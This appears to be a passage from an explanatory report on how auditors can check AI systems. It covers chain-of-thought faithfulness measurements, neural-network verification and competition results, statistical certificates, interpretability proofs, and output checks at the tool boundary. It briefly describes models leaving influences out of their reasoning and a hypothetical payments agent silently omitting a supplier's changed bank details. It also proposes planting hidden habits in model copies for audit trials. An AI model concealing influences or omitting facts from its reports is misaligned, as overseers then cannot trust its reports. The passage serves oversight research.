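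*Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher faithfulness rates for reasoning models, but the rate depends on which method classifies the reasoning. Claude Sonnet judged 69.7% of the chains of reasoning faithful, while a combination of text patterns and another model put the figure at 82.6%. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is a labelling problem, like deciding whether a manager's message approves an invoice. The paper also warns against comparing its rates directly with the 2025 figures, because the questions, hints and classifiers differ.

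Its other main finding is that models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in the answers they gave users. An auditor who receives only the answers therefore misses some of the best evidence. Even the full reasoning can mislead, because it may mention the hint but leave out another influence. These tests measure only influences that researchers planted and knew to look for.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A company therefore can't assume that a faithfulness rate measured on one model will hold for the next one.

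### How a verifier proves something about a network

A model's weights produce its output, so checking them doesn't raise the problem of faithfulness. Neural-network verification uses the weights to prove that the output meets a condition for every input in a given region.

Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and apply a function called ReLU. ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged (the unit is "on") and turns a negative sum into 0 (the unit is "off"). Once a verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, only linear arithmetic remains, which solvers handle well. But n undecided units can have up to 2^n combinations of on and off. The networks for aircraft collision avoidance have 300 units each, which would give about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

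Bounds remove most of these. Take a network with one input x, two units a and b, and one output y:

```
a = ReLU(x + 2)
b = ReLU(x)
y = a − 2b
```

The claim is that y never exceeds 2.5 when x lies between −1 and 1.

1. The sum x + 2 lies between 1 and 3, so unit a is always on. This leaves two of the four combinations.
2. Unit a therefore gives at most 3, and unit b gives at least 0, so y is at most 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. It combines a = 3, which requires x = 1, with b = 0, which requires x to be 0 or less.
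3. The verifier now splits the problem. If b is off, x is at most 0 and y = x + 2, which is at most 2. If b is on, x is at least 0 and y = x + 2 − 2x = 2 − x, which is also at most 2.

The claim holds in both cases, so it holds for every x in the range. Testing values one by one could not show this, because there are infinitely many. If the bound in step 2 had been 2.5 or lower, the verifier could have stopped there. A loose bound can't produce a false proof, but it forces the verifier to split more cases or stop without an answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that very loose bounds can make a verifier fail on simple claims, but describes the approach as effective in practice.

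### The largest networks so far

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 13 programs tried to prove or refute more than 3,000 claims about neural networks. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 claims about it. Each claim was that the classifier would give a particular image the same label despite small changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image.

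DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, almost 5,000 times as many as VGG-16. Language models are even harder to check than their size alone would imply, because they are transformers, which multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Fixing some units as on or off therefore doesn't reduce a transformer to linear arithmetic.

The competition included 200 claims about two small vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the claims, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The designers had removed the easiest claims, so the program would probably do better on an ordinary selection. Another program, ACT, reported proving all 200, but the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof because the designers had also removed most claims with known counterexamples. The organisers counted ten incorrect or unsupported results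 from ACT on other networks.

Some of the size limit comes from hardware. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard verification programs need to hold all the weights and bounds in one GPU's memory. They adapt methods used to train large models to spread the work over several GPUs. This allows bigger networks, but extra memory alone doesn't tighten a loose bound.

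Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition's main track, gave 94 incorrect or unsupported results there, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had Claude write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal of making verifiers supply their proofs, so that the organisers don't have to trust the verifiers.

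### Why "harmless" has no formula

A verifier that could handle a large language model would still need a claim to prove. For the image classifier VGG-16, the claim is an inequality, such as that the score for "cat" stays above every other score. A language model reads and writes sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and nobody has a formula that is true of every harmless sequence and no others.

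The main difficulty is that the set of harmless answers has no simple shape. "Pay South today" and "Don't pay South today" differ by one word, and which of them does harm depends on whether South has delivered. The number of possible sequences is a lesser difficulty, although the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, an early language model, already allow about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. A region of images also contains far too many images to test one by one, but it has a simple shape, so a verifier can cover it with a few bounds.

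A trained classifier is a very long formula, so a company could define "harmless" as whatever the classifier accepts. In a proof that uses this definition, the classifier's mistakes would count as correct.

One set of tasks in the competition uses small classifiers that recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts a sentence and several rewordings into points, each described by 30 numbers. The verifier must then prove or refute the claim that the classifier is correct everywhere in the smallest box containing these points. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving the claim in 418 and refuting it in 662.

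A refutation may depend on a point in the box that no sentence produces, so the classifier may still handle every real rewording correctly. A proof doesn't cover a rewording that falls outside the box. The proofs also cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

### What researchers can prove instead

#### Robustness to small changes

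*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves, for particular inputs to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, that the most likely next token stays the same under any sufficiently small change. The method checks the 20 highest-scoring tokens directly, then uses a general bound on how far scores can move to rule out the rest of the vocabulary. The paper tests 50 inputs for each size of change. The method does not yet work for larger changes, and the paper identifies a tighter general bound as the most direct way to extend it.

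This proof is about a complete language model, but it covers very little of what an auditor needs. The method changes the numbers that represent the input, and a small change to those numbers may not correspond to any other word. The proof also covers only the next token, while an answer can contain hundreds of tokens, each depending on the earlier ones. If the most likely token begins a harmful answer, the proof shows only that the model will reliably begin that answer.

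#### Statistical certificates

An auditor can check larger networks by accepting a probabilistic guarantee instead of certainty. Two programs in the competition offer this through conformal prediction. For a language model, the auditor could draw 999 prompts at random from a defined set, such as last year's customer questions, and have a judge score each answer for harm. If the next prompt is also drawn at random from the same set, the probability that its answer scores worse than all 999 is at most 1 in 1,000.

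The argument requires only that each of the 1,000 answers is equally likely to be the worst, so it works for a model of any size. But it depends on random selection, and customers may ask different questions this year, while an attacker will look for a prompt that works. Even without attackers, a company that answers a million questions a day could expect up to 1,000 answers a day that score worse than anything in the sample. The certificate also applies only to the judge's scores, so it doesn't cover harm that the judge misses.

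If the set of possible inputs is small enough, the auditor can test all of them and doesn't need statistics. Suppose the payments agent receives a form with one of 200 suppliers and one of 500 amounts, and must reply "pay" or "hold". The auditor can run all 100,000 combinations. If the model always gives the same reply to the same form, the results amount to a proof of how it handles every form. This method no longer works once the form has a free-text field, because there are too many possible inputs to run.

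#### Proofs from an understood mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. They usually support an explanation of a circuit by giving examples and switching off parts of the network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) converts such explanations into claims that a solver can check, for example that the circuit needs a certain connection to do its task. The solver checks each claim over a finite set of inputs and a limited choice of output tokens.

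Knowing the mechanism can also shorten a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of how the network worked. But small errors that the explanation didn't account for accumulated across the network and weakened the guarantee.

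Unlike tests, these proofs give an auditor a reason why the model behaves as it does. But a proof about one circuit doesn't extend to other tasks that the same weights perform. An auditor who had proved how the payments agent compares an amount with $10,000 couldn't use that proof to predict what the agent does when an invoice contains an instruction.

### Inside the model or at the tool boundary

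Guo and colleagues want auditors to be able to inspect a system's internal reasoning. On this view, a clean trace isn't enough. For example, a model might omit one supplier's changed bank details from its summaries, and an audit of the trace would miss this at least until that supplier changed its details.

The opposing view is that an auditor should check the model's outputs and treat the model itself as untrusted. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* takes this approach by verifying the structured computations around a language model with a proof checker and declaring whatever depends on a model or a person as an assumption. This design suits the payments rule because the transfer tool can refuse an unapproved payment regardless of why the model proposed it.

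*Position* also favours checking outputs. It describes AKOrN, a neural Sudoku solver that still broke the rules on about 10.5% of unusually hard puzzles after 4,096 attempts at each. A short program can reject grids that break the rules, and the same program still works when a company replaces its model, whereas a proof about weights applies only to the version that the researchers examined.

For exact rules about typed actions, the boundary view has the better case today. It is much weaker for misleading summaries and bad advice, where nobody can write the rule as a formula. Without a formula, weight verification has no claim to prove either. Looking inside the model can still provide evidence of these problems, such as a suspicious line of reasoning or a circuit that responds to one supplier's name, but not yet a guarantee.

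Researchers could estimate how much the boundary view leaves out by studying records of serious failures of deployed agents. For each failure, they would ask whether a rule on tool calls, written beforehand by someone who didn't know about the incident, would have stopped it. If such rules would have stopped nearly all of the failures, companies would have little reason to pay for access to a model's internals. Better rules at the boundary wouldn't be enough if many of the failures consisted of harmful text or permitted calls made for bad reasons.

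To test the other view, researchers could train hidden habits into copies of a model, such as omitting one supplier's bank details. Two groups of auditors would then have the same number of hours to find them. Both could run the model as often as they liked, but only the second would also get the reasoning and the weights. Some of the habits should leave no sign in the written reasoning, because otherwise the test couldn't show whether the weights had helped. If the second group found no more habits than the first, the extra access would have added nothing that these auditors could use. If it found habits that the first group missed, companies that buy closed models would have grounds to demand such access, at least for an independent auditor.
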